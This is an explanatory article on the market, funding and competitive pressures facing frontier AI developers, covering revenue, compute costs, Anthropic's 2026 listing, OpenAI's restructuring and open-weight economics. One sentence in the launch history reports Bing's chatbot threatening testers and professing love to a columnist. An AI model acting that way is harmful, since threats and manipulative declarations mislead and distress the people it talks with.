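# Competitive and market pressures on frontier AI developers since the 2023 generative AI boom

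## How AI development became a large commercial industry

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are the best-known American examples. Until late 2022, most of this work took place in research laboratories that sold very little. On 30 November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that anyone could use for free. Within months, the laboratories were selling products in a fast-growing market, and competing in it required far more money and computing power than they had.

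### What a frontier developer makes and sells

The core product is a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. Most current models also handle images and sound. A model's behavior depends on its weights, a very long list of numbers. Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights.

Training produces the weights. They start as more or less random numbers. The developer feeds the program enormous quantities of text and has it guess each next fragment. After each batch of guesses, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the right answer more likely. Later rounds of training, which use human ratings and tasks that a computer can mark, turn this text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions. The work can occupy tens of thousands of specialised chips for months, and the developer pays for all of it before the model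 brings in any revenue.

Inference is running the finished model to answer users. The weights stay fixed, but every answer takes processing power, so costs rise with use. By contrast, once a company has written ordinary software such as a word processor, each additional document costs it almost nothing. The industry calls the processing power used for training and inference "compute".

Developers meter usage in tokens, which are word fragments; a typical English word is slightly more than one token. According to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a firm that researches technology companies, Anthropic charges $2 per million tokens that a customer sends to its mid-priced model, Sonnet 5.5, and $10 per million tokens that the model returns. A customer who sends a 3,000-token report and receives a 500-token summary therefore pays about 1.1 cents. The same job on the more capable Opus 5.5 costs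 2.2 cents. Each request costs little, but an agent (a model that works through a long task by itself, reading files and running programs) can make a great many requests in an afternoon.

Most business customers pay for what they use through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to another company's model. A bank or a hospital can thus build the model into its own systems without holding a copy. Individuals and office teams more often buy a subscription to a finished application. Anthropic's cheapest paid plan for individuals costs $20 a month. According to Sacra, usage charges brought in 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and subscriptions brought in the other 21%. OpenAI, which has a much larger consumer audience, started with subscriptions.

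Under both arrangements the developer keeps the weights to itself, which makes the model proprietary. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run them. The developer gives up control over who uses the model and cannot charge every user for access, since any firm with suitable chips can offer the same model as a service.

Few developers own all the chips they need, so most rent computing in data centres owned by cloud providers. The largest providers are Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which also run online marketplaces where businesses buy access to models. A developer may therefore depend on a cloud provider for both its computing and a good part of its sales.

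### Before and after November 2022

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory and set up a profit-making arm in 2019, the year Microsoft first invested in it. It began selling API access to its language models in 2020, mainly to programmers. The Information, a technology news site, later reported OpenAI's 2022 revenue as $28 million. DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, worked mostly for its owner. Anthropic had no product on sale. Former OpenAI researchers had founded it in 2021 with $124 million, which Sacra says paid for initial research into reliable and steerable AI systems.

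ChatGPT ran on a model only modestly better than those OpenAI was already selling, but anyone could now use it for free by typing into a box on a web page. OpenAI called it a research preview. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, announced a million users after five days. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that 100 million people used it in January 2023, though they relied on web-traffic data, so the exact number is uncertain. They thought this was the fastest growth of any consumer application up to then. On 1 February, nine weeks after ChatGPT's release, OpenAI announced a paid version at $20 a month.

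Google had the most to lose, because a chatbot that answers questions directly might draw people away from the search pages where Google sells advertising. In December 2022, The New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" and that chief executive Sundar Pichai had reassigned several teams to work on AI products. Google already had the technology. Its researchers had published the transformer, the design underlying ChatGPT and its competitors, in 2017, and it had shown a conversational model, LaMDA, in 2021. But it had not released LaMDA to the general public. CNBC reported that executives were still telling staff in December 2022 that a company of Google's size had to be more careful than a start-up because people trust its answers.

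That caution lasted about two months. On 6 February 2023 Google announced a chatbot, Bard. The next day Microsoft presented a new version of its Bing search engine that used an OpenAI model, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge that he wanted people to know Microsoft had made Google dance. Both launches went badly in ways that suggest haste. An advertisement for Bard contained a false answer about the James Webb Space Telescope, and on the day Reuters pointed this out, Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value. Bing's chatbot produced threats against some testers and declarations of love to a newspaper columnist during long conversations, and ten days after the presentation Microsoft limited each conversation to five exchanges. By the end of March Google had opened Bard to the public in the United States and Britain, OpenAI had released a stronger model,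 GPT-4, and Anthropic had launched its own assistant, Claude.

Anthropic's revenue gives an idea of how much the business has grown since then. An unconfirmed figure puts it at $41 million for the whole of 2023. *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026) reported $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, based on the prospectus the company issued before selling shares to the public. That is about 400 times as much in half the time, and would still be about 200 times as much if 2023 revenue was double the unconfirmed figure. Most of the growth came after the start of 2025, when Anthropic (2025) put its run-rate revenue (recent revenue multiplied up to a full year) at about $1 billion. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was fourteen times that of the first half of 2025.

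### The main companies in December 2026

- OpenAI makes ChatGPT, which Sacra credits with more than a billion weekly users in August 2026. Microsoft has backed it since 2019, beginning with $1 billion according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026), and the Japanese investment group SoftBank is another large shareholder. OpenAI filed for a stock-market listing on 8 June 2026, by PitchBook's (2026) account.
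- Anthropic makes Claude and sells mostly to businesses. Amazon and Google are its main corporate backers. It listed on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, the largest share offering in history according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).
- Google makes the Gemini models and needs no backer of the same kind, since advertising and its other businesses pay for the work. It designs its own AI chips and can put Gemini into products that people already use, such as its search engine and the Android phone system.
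- Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, also pays for its models out of advertising. It became a large force in the field in 2023 by letting others download the weights of its Llama models.
- xAI makes the Grok models. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, started it in 2023, and in February 2026 his rocket company SpaceX absorbed it. Its money now comes through SpaceX, which raised $75 billion in a share offering of its own in June 2026.
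- DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are the Chinese developers that American companies most often meet as competitors, and both release their leading models with open weights. DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, High-Flyer. Moonshot, which makes Kimi K3, counts the online retailer Alibaba among its investors, and Alibaba publishes a family of open-weight models too, under the name Qwen.

Microsoft and Amazon also partly belong on this list because they train models, though they are better known in AI as investors and suppliers of computing. Microsoft released several of its own models in April 2026, which SiliconANGLE links to an effort to rely less on OpenAI.

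### Three kinds of rivalry

Talk of an "AI race" tends to run together three pressures that can push a developer in different directions.

Like other businesses, AI developers compete to win and keep paying customers, both individuals and companies, on price, quality, convenience and trust. Buyers can put pressure on a developer even when no competitor has done anything new. In June 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, some companies were already reconsidering their AI spending and looking into cheaper models.

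AI developers compete for investors' money, chips, data-centre space and electricity, which they need before they can sell anything. A developer can do well with customers and still run short of these resources. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had at times wanted more computing than cloud providers were willing to supply, according to *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026). Developers raise such large sums that one company's share sale can make it harder for another to raise money. SpaceX and Anthropic together raised more than $156 billion from share buyers within about five months, and Axios reported that Google planned to raise another $80 billion for its own AI expansion.

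Rivalry to be first to a capability is harder to observe because it leaves no sales records. A developer may want to build the first model that can do original mathematics or run a research project alone, whether or not anyone wants to buy it. The motive may be prestige, a belief that whoever gets there first will shape what follows, or fear of what a less careful competitor would do with the lead. An open letter of March 2023, signed by more than a thousand people, described this pressure. It called for a six-month moratorium on the grounds that AI laboratories were in an "out-of-control race" (quoted by Contrary Research). The letter is good evidence that people in and around the field believed in such a race, but weaker evidence of any particular company's motives. Musk signed the letter and announced xAI that July.

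Two AI companies can be both rivals and business partners. Google's Gemini competes with Claude for users, but Google has also invested in Anthropic, supplies much of its computing and sells Claude to its own cloud customers. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue passes through marketplaces belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which compete with it for users. Google and Anthropic each have to consider both the rivalry and the partnership when they set prices or sign contracts.

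Rivalry for customers explains Google's launch of Bard in early 2023 better than a race for more capable AI, although people often describe the events of that period as the start of such a race. Google already had a capable chatbot and had chosen not to release it until its search audience came under threat. Other choices are harder to attribute to one kind of rivalry. A developer that keeps its weights private may be protecting its sales, or denying competitors a short cut to the same abilities. One that agrees to buy all its computing from a single supplier probably could not get the money or the chips on better terms. If a company cuts short the testing of a new model, the cause could be a customer's deadline or a competitor's expected announcement, and a remedy for one might do nothing about the other. Deciding which rivalry explains a choice requires looking at the contracts, prices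 and order of events in each case.

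## Why building leading models requires so much outside capital

A frontier developer has to start paying for its next model before the last one has earned much. For most of the time since 2023, OpenAI and Anthropic spent more than they took in, and investors covered the difference.

### How the costs build up

Before committing to a large training run, a developer's staff test ideas about data, design and training methods on smaller models, and most of those experiments never become part of a product. Both the experiments and the training run need data centres. The largest take about two years to build, according to *Trends in AI*, a set of estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that measures the resources going into AI. A typical one-gigawatt site draws as much power as roughly a million American homes. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that such a site costs $38 billion up front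 and $0.9 billion a year to operate. A developer can rent instead of building, but then the owner has to find the $38 billion and will usually want a long contract in return.

Once a model is on sale, its developer must also pay for the computing that runs it. Ten times as much use costs the provider roughly ten times as much, according to an expert interviewed for Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. A heavy user on a $20 subscription may therefore use more than $20 worth of computing, so subscriptions have usage limits. Better chips and software keep lowering the cost of each answer. But usage has risen faster, so total spending has kept climbing, as Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported.

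The finished model then starts to lose its lead. PitchBook analysts put the half-life of a lead on benchmarks (standard tests of ability) at six to twelve months. This is an investor's rule of thumb, not a measurement, but Anthropic's sales in 2026 fit it. Its revenue growth fell from about 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) attributed the slowdown partly to users' dislike of several Claude releases at a time when OpenAI's Astra model impressed them. He also mentioned a possible seasonal dip, so rivalry may not explain all of the slowdown.

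Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained in a 2025 interview how a developer can lose more money every year even when each of its models is profitable. In his example, each model earns twice its training cost the year after it is trained, but by then the developer is spending ten times as much to train the next one.

| Year | Revenue from last year's model | Cost of training the next model | Result for the year |
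|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | $100 million | −$100 million |
| 2 | $200 million | $1 billion | −$800 million |
| 3 | $2 billion | $10 billion | −$8 billion |

The example leaves out serving costs, but the reasoning doesn't depend on them. Suppose this year's model costs C to train and earns r × C next year, while next year's model costs g × C. The company loses money whenever g, the growth in training cost, is larger than r, the return on each model. Outside investors have to cover the loss until training costs grow more slowly or models earn more.

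### How fast training costs are rising

Epoch AI estimates, in a figure updated in November 2026, that the cost of training a leading model grows 3.5-fold a year. Two of its other figures imply nearly the same rate. The computing used in leading training runs has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown about 49% a year since 2023, so costs would grow about 3.4-fold a year (5 ÷ 1.49). In Amodei's terms, a model would have to bring in about 3.5 times its training cost within a year to pay for its successor.

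An older, lower estimate came from Epoch AI, which found in 2024 that across 45 leading models, training costs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. It counted only the wear on the chips and the electricity for the final training run. By that method, GPT-4, released in March 2023, cost about $40 million, whereas Sam Altman said that year that it had cost more than $100 million. Both figures can be right because the lower one leaves out researchers' pay and all the runs before the final one.

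The record cost of a training run rose about tenfold between GPT-4 and July 2026, to hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which charts data from Epoch AI. Growth of 3.5-fold a year would have multiplied it about 65 times, so it would be a mistake to simply project that rate forward. Missing data may explain part of the gap, since developers now publish little about how they train their best models.

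The final training run accounts for only a small part of what a developer spends. Josh You (2026), in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, found that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI's spending has tripled each year from a higher base, and the company committed to about $50 billion of computing for 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. Most of this money goes to experiments, serving users and other training runs.

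### What Anthropic's accounts show

Outsiders had to rely on leaks and estimates for these companies' finances until Anthropic published its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October 2026. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, analyzed the quarterly figures. Anthropic spent $2.51 on computing and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025, but only 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. The ratio fell because revenue grew about thirtyfold over those fifteen months, from $376 million to $11.6 billion, while computing and infrastructure spending grew about sixfold.

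Anthropic's existing models cost little to run compared with the revenue they bring in. In the first half of 2026, serving customers cost $2.4 billion, or about 15 cents for each dollar of revenue. Research and development cost $9.7 billion, four times as much. Some of that went on things other than computing, probably researchers' pay and other research costs. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) describes the $9.7 billion as computing and infrastructure for future models, but Franzen put Anthropic's entire computing and infrastructure bill for those six months at $8.95 billion. Even if all $2.4 billion of serving costs went on computing, about $6.5 billion of that bill remains, and most of it probably went on research.

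Anthropic's accounts therefore look much like Amodei's example, except that revenue had nearly caught up. The company made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026, its first in the six quarters the prospectus covered. An amended prospectus, examined in detail in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), added an operating loss of $567 million for the third quarter. Anthropic attributed the loss partly to renting $5.0 billion of computing at short notice, at much higher prices than it pays under multi-year contracts. This pushed computing costs back up to about 58 cents per dollar of revenue. The company also blamed a $2.0 billion charge for matching its employees' charitable donations. That charge involved no cash, and without it the quarter would have shown an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The expensive computing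 matters more for the future, because a company that keeps outgrowing the capacity it has reserved will again have to pay the higher price or turn customers away.

OpenAI was further from covering its costs. The journalist Ed Zitron made its 2025 accounts public, and the Financial Times verified them. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, lists $13.07 billion of revenue against $34 billion of costs, so OpenAI spent $2.60 for every dollar it took in.

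### The $80.7 billion loss

Anthropic's prospectus reported an operating loss of $693 million for the first half of 2026, meaning that running the business cost that much more than it brought in. The net loss was far larger, at $80.7 billion, and drew the most attention of any number in the prospectus. Nolan called it one of the largest half-year losses any company had ever recorded.

Most of the difference comes from convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares instead of being repaid. Suppose an investor lends a company $100 through a note that converts into ten shares, each worth $10 at the time. If the share price rises to $40, the company owes the investor shares worth $400. Accounting rules treat the extra $300 as a loss, although no money has left the company and the price rose because investors became more optimistic about the company. Anthropic's valuation rose steeply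 in early 2026, and revaluing its notes and similar instruments produced $72.4 billion of the reported loss. Related agreements to buy notes added most of the rest.

Existing shareholders give up some value because the noteholders receive shares worth far more than they paid, but Anthropic did not have to raise money to cover its loss. Its operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash over the same six months, after using up $1.5 billion a year earlier. Franzen reported that the improvement came partly from the timing of customers' payments and Anthropic's own bills, so it may overstate the underlying change. The revaluation of notes also inflated the net loss for 2025, which IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026) gave as $41.97 billion. Parekh put the loss without the revaluation at about $7.7 billion, which is a better guide to how much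 outside money the company needed.

### How the search for money changed the companies

OpenAI's founders announced $1 billion in pledges when they set it up as a non-profit in 2015. By OpenAI's account, it received only a little over $90 million from other donors and under $45 million from Elon Musk. A non-profit cannot sell shares, and by 2017 the founders had concluded that they would need much more computing power than donations could buy.

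Emails between Elon Musk and OpenAI's other founders became public after Musk sued the company. In December 2018, after leaving the board, Musk wrote that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." OpenAI published that message in 2024 as part of its defence and chose emails that helped its case, but they are still good evidence that both sides had agreed on roughly how much money was needed. They had disagreed about who should control the company. According to OpenAI, Musk had wanted a majority of the shares in a new for-profit company, control of its board and the post of chief executive, and the others had refused.

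In 2019, OpenAI set up a profit-making arm, which its non-profit controlled, and capped what investors could earn from it. The first investors could receive up to 100 times their money, and anything above the cap would go to the non-profit. The arrangement also let OpenAI offer employees a stake, which helped it compete with Google for researchers.

OpenAI's cap on investors' returns became an obstacle as it sought larger sums. OpenAI wrote in December 2024 that investors at this scale "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". Some investors had contracts that depended on a change. SoftBank, for example, could reduce a promised investment of up to $40 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025. In October 2025, OpenAI converted its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated public purpose as well as its shareholders' interests,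 and replaced the capped stakes with ordinary shares. The non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, and Microsoft received about 27%.

OpenAI removed the limit on investors' returns because it needed capital. It had also planned to end the non-profit's control, but dropped that plan in May 2025 after objections from former employees and others, and after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints the company's board.

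Musk argued in court that Altman and his colleagues had betrayed the charitable purpose he had paid for. A jury rejected his $150 billion lawsuit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The verdict removed a serious threat to OpenAI's new structure, but it does not show that OpenAI had no other way to pay for its work, because a jury could reject Musk's legal claims without deciding that question.

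Anthropic avoided a conversion of this kind because it became a public benefit corporation early on, but it still had to sell many shares without giving the buyers control. Under the structure in its prospectus, a company owned by the seven founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic elects a majority of the board. Business partners mostly hold non-voting shares.

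Investors accepted these terms. On 18 November 2026, Anthropic priced its initial public offering at $83 a share (Anthropic, 2026). This was above the $70 to $78 it had proposed eight days earlier during a fall in technology shares, but the resulting valuation of $1.5 trillion was well below the $2 trillion some news outlets had suggested (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion*). The offering was reported to have raised $81.3 billion when trading began, and the total rose to $93.5 billion after the banks handling the sale exercised an option to buy another 147 million shares. Anthropic received $91.6 billion of this, and existing shareholders who sold received the rest (Anthropic, 2026). Seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia, bought a further $26.0 billion of non-voting shares at the same price.

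OpenAI has been slower than Anthropic to go public. In June, Axios expected that investors could read OpenAI's prospectus and compare the two companies before Anthropic set its IPO price. By November, OpenAI did not plan to list until 2027, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026).

### Can a developer keep up without very large backers?

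People often conclude from sums like these that no developer can stay at the frontier without very large backers. They reason that leading models take an enormous amount of computing, and that because leads are short, a developer must soon build another model at even greater expense. In this view, revenue from the previous, cheaper model cannot cover the next one, and only a handful of companies and investors are rich enough to supply the difference.

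DeepSeek is the usual counterexample to the claim about computing, but the cost it reported was only for the final training run of its V3 model. In December 2024, the company said that run had taken 2.788 million chip-hours, or about $5.6 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. When the wider public took notice in January 2025, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value in a day. As DeepSeek itself said, the figure left out earlier research and experiments. It was also based on renting, and buying the 2,048 chips used in the eight-week run would have cost several times as much. DeepSeek also had the backing of the hedge fund High-Flyer, which had bought thousands of Nvidia chips years earlier.

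V3 also roughly matched models that American developers had released some months earlier. DeepSeek showed that a skilled team can closely follow the leading developers on a much smaller budget, even if its backer is not one of the world's largest companies, but it did not show that a team can stay ahead on that budget.

Anthropic may be better evidence against the idea that the company with the most computing power wins. Epoch AI's researchers judged that it almost certainly had much less computing power than OpenAI in 2025, yet its models competed with OpenAI's for the same business customers and its revenue grew rapidly. A developer evidently needs a lot of computing power to compete at this level, but it can do so with considerably less than its largest rival.

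Google could develop Gemini without persuading outside investors to back it. In May 2026 its parent company, Alphabet, expected to make $175 billion to $185 billion of capital investments that year, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic’s CFO Reveals the Compute Gamble That Could Sink Any AI Company* (2026). Few companies are large enough to pay that much, and Alphabet's plan to raise $80 billion for AI suggests that even it no longer wants to rely on its own income alone. Epoch AI estimated in June 2026 that the combined capital spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter, although the estimate does not show that Alphabet itself had reached that point.

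Anthropic's sales could not pay for its next model in 2025, but that was much less true a year later. By the end of June 2026, the company had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. Mowshowitz concluded that it had spent very little money. By simple subtraction, it had used a net total of less than $10 billion of investors' money to become one of the leading developers.

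That subtraction makes the need for capital look smaller than it was. Financing brought in $110.8 billion in the first half of 2026, so Anthropic had held most of the money for less than six months. Anthropic also rents most of its computing from cloud companies, which had already spent their own capital on the buildings and chips. Its costs are still rising steeply. At the third-quarter rate of about $40 billion a year, $131.7 billion would pay for more than three years of computing. If spending kept quadrupling every year, it would last about fifteen months without revenue.

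Revenue will help, and the November share sale nearly doubled Anthropic's reserve. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Hutcheson, 2026) examined Anthropic's plans and concluded that a shortage of finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on its growth, even though the largest developers plan to build far more than their profits could pay for. The unspent cash also helps Anthropic sign long-term contracts, because suppliers reserve capacity years ahead only for customers that look able to pay, and Anthropic has promised to spend several times its reserve on computing. Each of the developers considered here has needed someone to pay for computing well before customers did, but that backer does not have to be a technology giant. A hedge fund, an advertising business and stock-market investors have all provided the money.

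## Why most leading developers keep their models proprietary

Whoever pays for a developer's computing expects a return, and most leading developers plan to provide it by charging for use of their models. The main commercial reason for keeping a model's weights private is that other companies can charge for the same model once the weights are published. Developers also give safety reasons. Several companies, however, have found publishing weights commercially worthwhile.

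### Degrees of openness

Developers make separate decisions about a model's weights, its licence and the research behind it, although people tend to call models either "open" or "closed".

| Arrangement | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Weights, training data, code and an account of the method | OLMo, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI |
| Open weights, permissive licence | Weights that anyone may run, change and sell as a service | OpenAI's gpt-oss |
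| Open weights, restricted licence | Weights, with limits on some users or uses | Meta's Llama 2 |
| Service with published research | Paid access and a detailed paper | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| Service only | Paid access | OpenAI's GPT-4 |
| Mostly in-house use | The developer's own applications | Meta's Muse Spark at its launch |

"Open source" has a stricter meaning than "open weights". The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source software, said in July 2023 that Llama 2 did not qualify because Meta restricted its use, according to Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple’s ‘Constrained’ Platform Is the ‘Major Reason’ He’s Pushing*. For example, companies with more than 700 million monthly users had to ask Meta for a licence, which let Meta refuse its largest competitors.

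A competitor that obtains a model's weights can sell the model immediately, but it cannot easily work out which data and experiments produced them. If it has only a full account of the method, it can skip many failed experiments but must still pay for its own training run. Google's competitors gained a great deal from its transformer paper without ever having the weights of its models. DeepSeek publishes weights and long technical reports but not its training data.

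### OpenAI's path from publishing to selling access

OpenAI's founders said in 2015 that they would encourage researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. Musk has said he chose the name because he wanted a transparent laboratory that published all its research (Kahn, 2023, *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe’*). Yet in January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's research director, wrote to Musk and the other founders that the laboratory should become less open as it got closer to building advanced AI. He added that sharing everything would help with recruitment in the meantime, and Musk replied "Yup".

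In February 2019 OpenAI described its language model GPT-2 but held back the largest version, saying that people might use it to produce misleading text in bulk. It released the weights of smaller versions in stages and those of the largest that November. In 2020 it published a paper giving GPT-3's size and mix of training data, but it kept the weights private and sold access through an API. OpenAI said at the time that sales would help pay for research, that smaller firms could not run so large a model themselves, and that it could cut off customers who misused the service.

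GPT-4 followed in March 2023, and this time OpenAI withheld most of the research as well. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) disclosed that the model was a transformer, trained on public and licensed data and refined using human feedback. The report omitted the model's size, hardware, training compute, data composition and training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models.

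### Can the two motives be told apart?

OpenAI appears to have withheld GPT-4's research details mainly because of competition. Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told Kahn that the primary reason was that "it is simply a competitive environment" and OpenAI did not want rivals to copy its work quickly. He said safety would become an important reason later, when models could do more harm. His admission is fairly reliable because companies seldom exaggerate their commercial motives. OpenAI also kept secret the number of chips and the carbon footprint, which would help a competitor estimate costs but would hardly help someone planning an attack.

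There is a safety argument for withholding even such details, because published methods can help less careful developers catch up. But a company would want the same secrecy for commercial reasons. OpenAI may also have had an unstated legal motive, since a list of training data would have helped copyright holders sue. Several groups of authors sued later that year.

The safety case for withholding weights is stronger. Once weights are released, anyone who has them can retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, and the developer cannot monitor use, suspend accounts or recall a faulty version. But keeping weights private also lets the developer charge for access, so the decision is consistent with either a safety or a commercial motive.

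A developer's motives are easier to judge when commercial interest and concern for safety would lead it to act differently. OpenAI had no product to protect when it delayed GPT-2, which suggests real concern about misuse, though some researchers suspected a bid for publicity. Confidential disclosure is another test, because a developer can let independent reviewers examine a model without handing it to competitors. A developer that cares mainly about safety should be willing to do this often. In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI said it planned to give technical details to outside parties who could advise on how to weigh competition and safety against scientific openness.

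### How published weights undercut usage fees

A company that hosts someone else's open-weight model pays for chips, electricity and staff, but not for the research that produced the model. It can therefore profit by charging only slightly more than its running costs. If the original developer charges much more, customers can move to the cheaper host and keep using the same model.

Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 give an idea of what a developer could lose by publishing its model weights. Serving customers cost Anthropic $2.4 billion and brought in $16.3 billion, leaving $13.9 billion towards a research bill of $9.7 billion. If it had published its weights and competing hosts had pushed the price down to 20% above the cost of serving, the same usage would have brought in about $2.9 billion, leaving less than $0.5 billion for research. Lower prices would attract more use, but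 usage would have to grow about twentyfold to cover the research bill.

Other companies are already able to host openly released models. When Meta published Muse Spark Open in October 2026, seven outside companies offered it on their own platforms the same day, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). A customer may not even need a host, since two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers can together run the model.

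A developer that publishes its model can limit the business it loses to other hosts. It might serve the model more cheaply than they can, attract customers who want support from the model's developer, or write a licence that makes large hosts pay. It can also delay publishing the model until it has a better one to sell.

### When giving a model away pays

The analyst firm Futurum Group argued in *Meta Reopens Its Models* that a company deciding whether to publish a finished model can ignore the training cost, because that money is already spent. The relevant cost is the revenue it gives up by publishing. This explains why a developer might publish a model it has already built, but to justify paying for the next one, it needs to expect some other income or benefit.

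One way a developer can earn money from a free model is by selling a complement, a product that people buy more of when something used with it becomes cheaper. Free models make chips and cloud computing more useful. They can also help a company that sells advertising, if outside developers improve the technology it uses in its own applications. Publishing a model can also hurt a competitor, because a free model that is nearly as good limits what the leader can charge. A company that is behind loses few sales of its own by publishing.

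Free models also attract users who build on them. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a count of more than 150,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, by August 2026. Some of that work is useful to Alibaba, and engineers who know Qwen may prefer to stay with it. But the count does not show how many businesses use Qwen or pay Alibaba.

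### A formal model of the choice

Xu and colleagues modeled how an established developer might choose its price and openness together when it expects a competitor. In the first of two periods, the developer sells to a single customer, which adapts the AI model into an application for the public. In the second, a new developer offers an alternative and the customer decides whether to switch.

The established developer first chooses a high or low fee per unit of use, *w*₁, and a level of openness, *η*₁. Openness means anything that makes the AI model easier to adapt, such as access to weights, documentation, tools and generous licence terms. The customer then chooses how much to adapt the model, *Q*₁. More adaptation makes a better application, and public use rises in proportion, so *Q*₁ also measures use. Adaptation costs the customer *cQ*₁² ÷ (1 + *η*₁), where *c* sets the general level of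 costs.

If the customer stays with the established developer in the second period, its experience with the old model divides its adaptation cost by 1 + *kQ*₁, where *k* measures how much it learns from use. If it switches to the rival, the established developer's earlier disclosures help it adapt the new model and divide the cost by 1 + *η*₁. In the outcomes that Xu and colleagues study, both developers charge the low fee and disclose everything in the second period, so the customer's choice depends only on these two reductions. It stays if *kQ*₁ is at least as large as *η*₁.

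Which strategy earns the most depends on *k*:

- When customers learn little from use, the developer charges the high fee, discloses everything and lets the customer leave. Xu and colleagues call this Harvest.
- With stronger learning, it keeps the high fee but discloses less, so that switching is harder. They call this Defend.
- With stronger learning still, it charges the low fee to encourage use. The customer gains enough experience to stay even though the developer discloses more than under Defend. They call this Dominate.

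Openness can therefore fall and then rise again as learning becomes more important. In one numerical example, openness stays at its maximum of 1.5 until *k* reaches about 0.19, then drops to about 0.32. It climbs slowly to 0.42 and then jumps to 1.14 when *k* passes about 0.24.

A law requiring full openness could backfire in this model. A developer that had charged the low fee to keep its customer would no longer be able to keep that customer, so it would raise the fee while it could. If the harm from the higher fee exceeds the later gain from easier switching, Xu and colleagues call the result an openness trap. The trap can disappear if customers can use their experience with one AI model to adapt another.

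The analysis also covers a merger between the established developer and its customer. The merged company pays no internal fee, and it discloses everything because its application team cannot switch to a competing model. It therefore adapts its AI model more in the first period. When learning is strong, the merger raises the two firms' joint profit, consumers' benefit and total welfare. When learning is weak, it can lower all three, because the application team may miss a competing model that would have been cheaper to adapt. Google builds applications on its own models, but this result does not predict that Google will publish Gemini, because the merged company in the analysis has no outside customers to lose.

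The largest omission in Xu and colleagues' model is competition from outside hosts that download the weights and undercut the developer. The model assumes that the developer controls the price of its service however much it discloses, so a fully open developer can still charge the high fee. It instead explains how openness hurts a developer by making a competitor's product easier to adopt. It also holds the quality of the underlying models fixed, leaves out research spending and safety, and assumes that the customer never plans ahead. Nobody has measured *k* for real customers, so the three strategies are possibilities, not findings about particular companies.

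### Meta's changes of policy

Meta offered its first Llama model to approved researchers in February 2023, and the weights leaked within about a week. In July it made Llama 2 available for "research and commercial use" (Confino, 2023, *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta's A.I. models open source*). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, explained a year later that Apple's control over what Meta could build for iPhones was a major reason to want technology that no competitor controlled. He also said that Meta did not depend on selling access to models and that "releasing Llama doesn't undercut our revenue" (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

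Zuckerberg expected Llama models to become the most advanced in the industry from 2025, but Llama 4 disappointed many developers that April. In July, he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open source. *Zuckerberg signals Meta won't open source all of its 'superintelligence' AI models* treated this as a possible change of priorities. Meta made that change on 8 April 2026, when it launched Muse Spark without publishing the weights. It put the model in its own assistant and offered an API only to selected partners, which Fortune (2026) described as even more proprietary than competitors' paid models.

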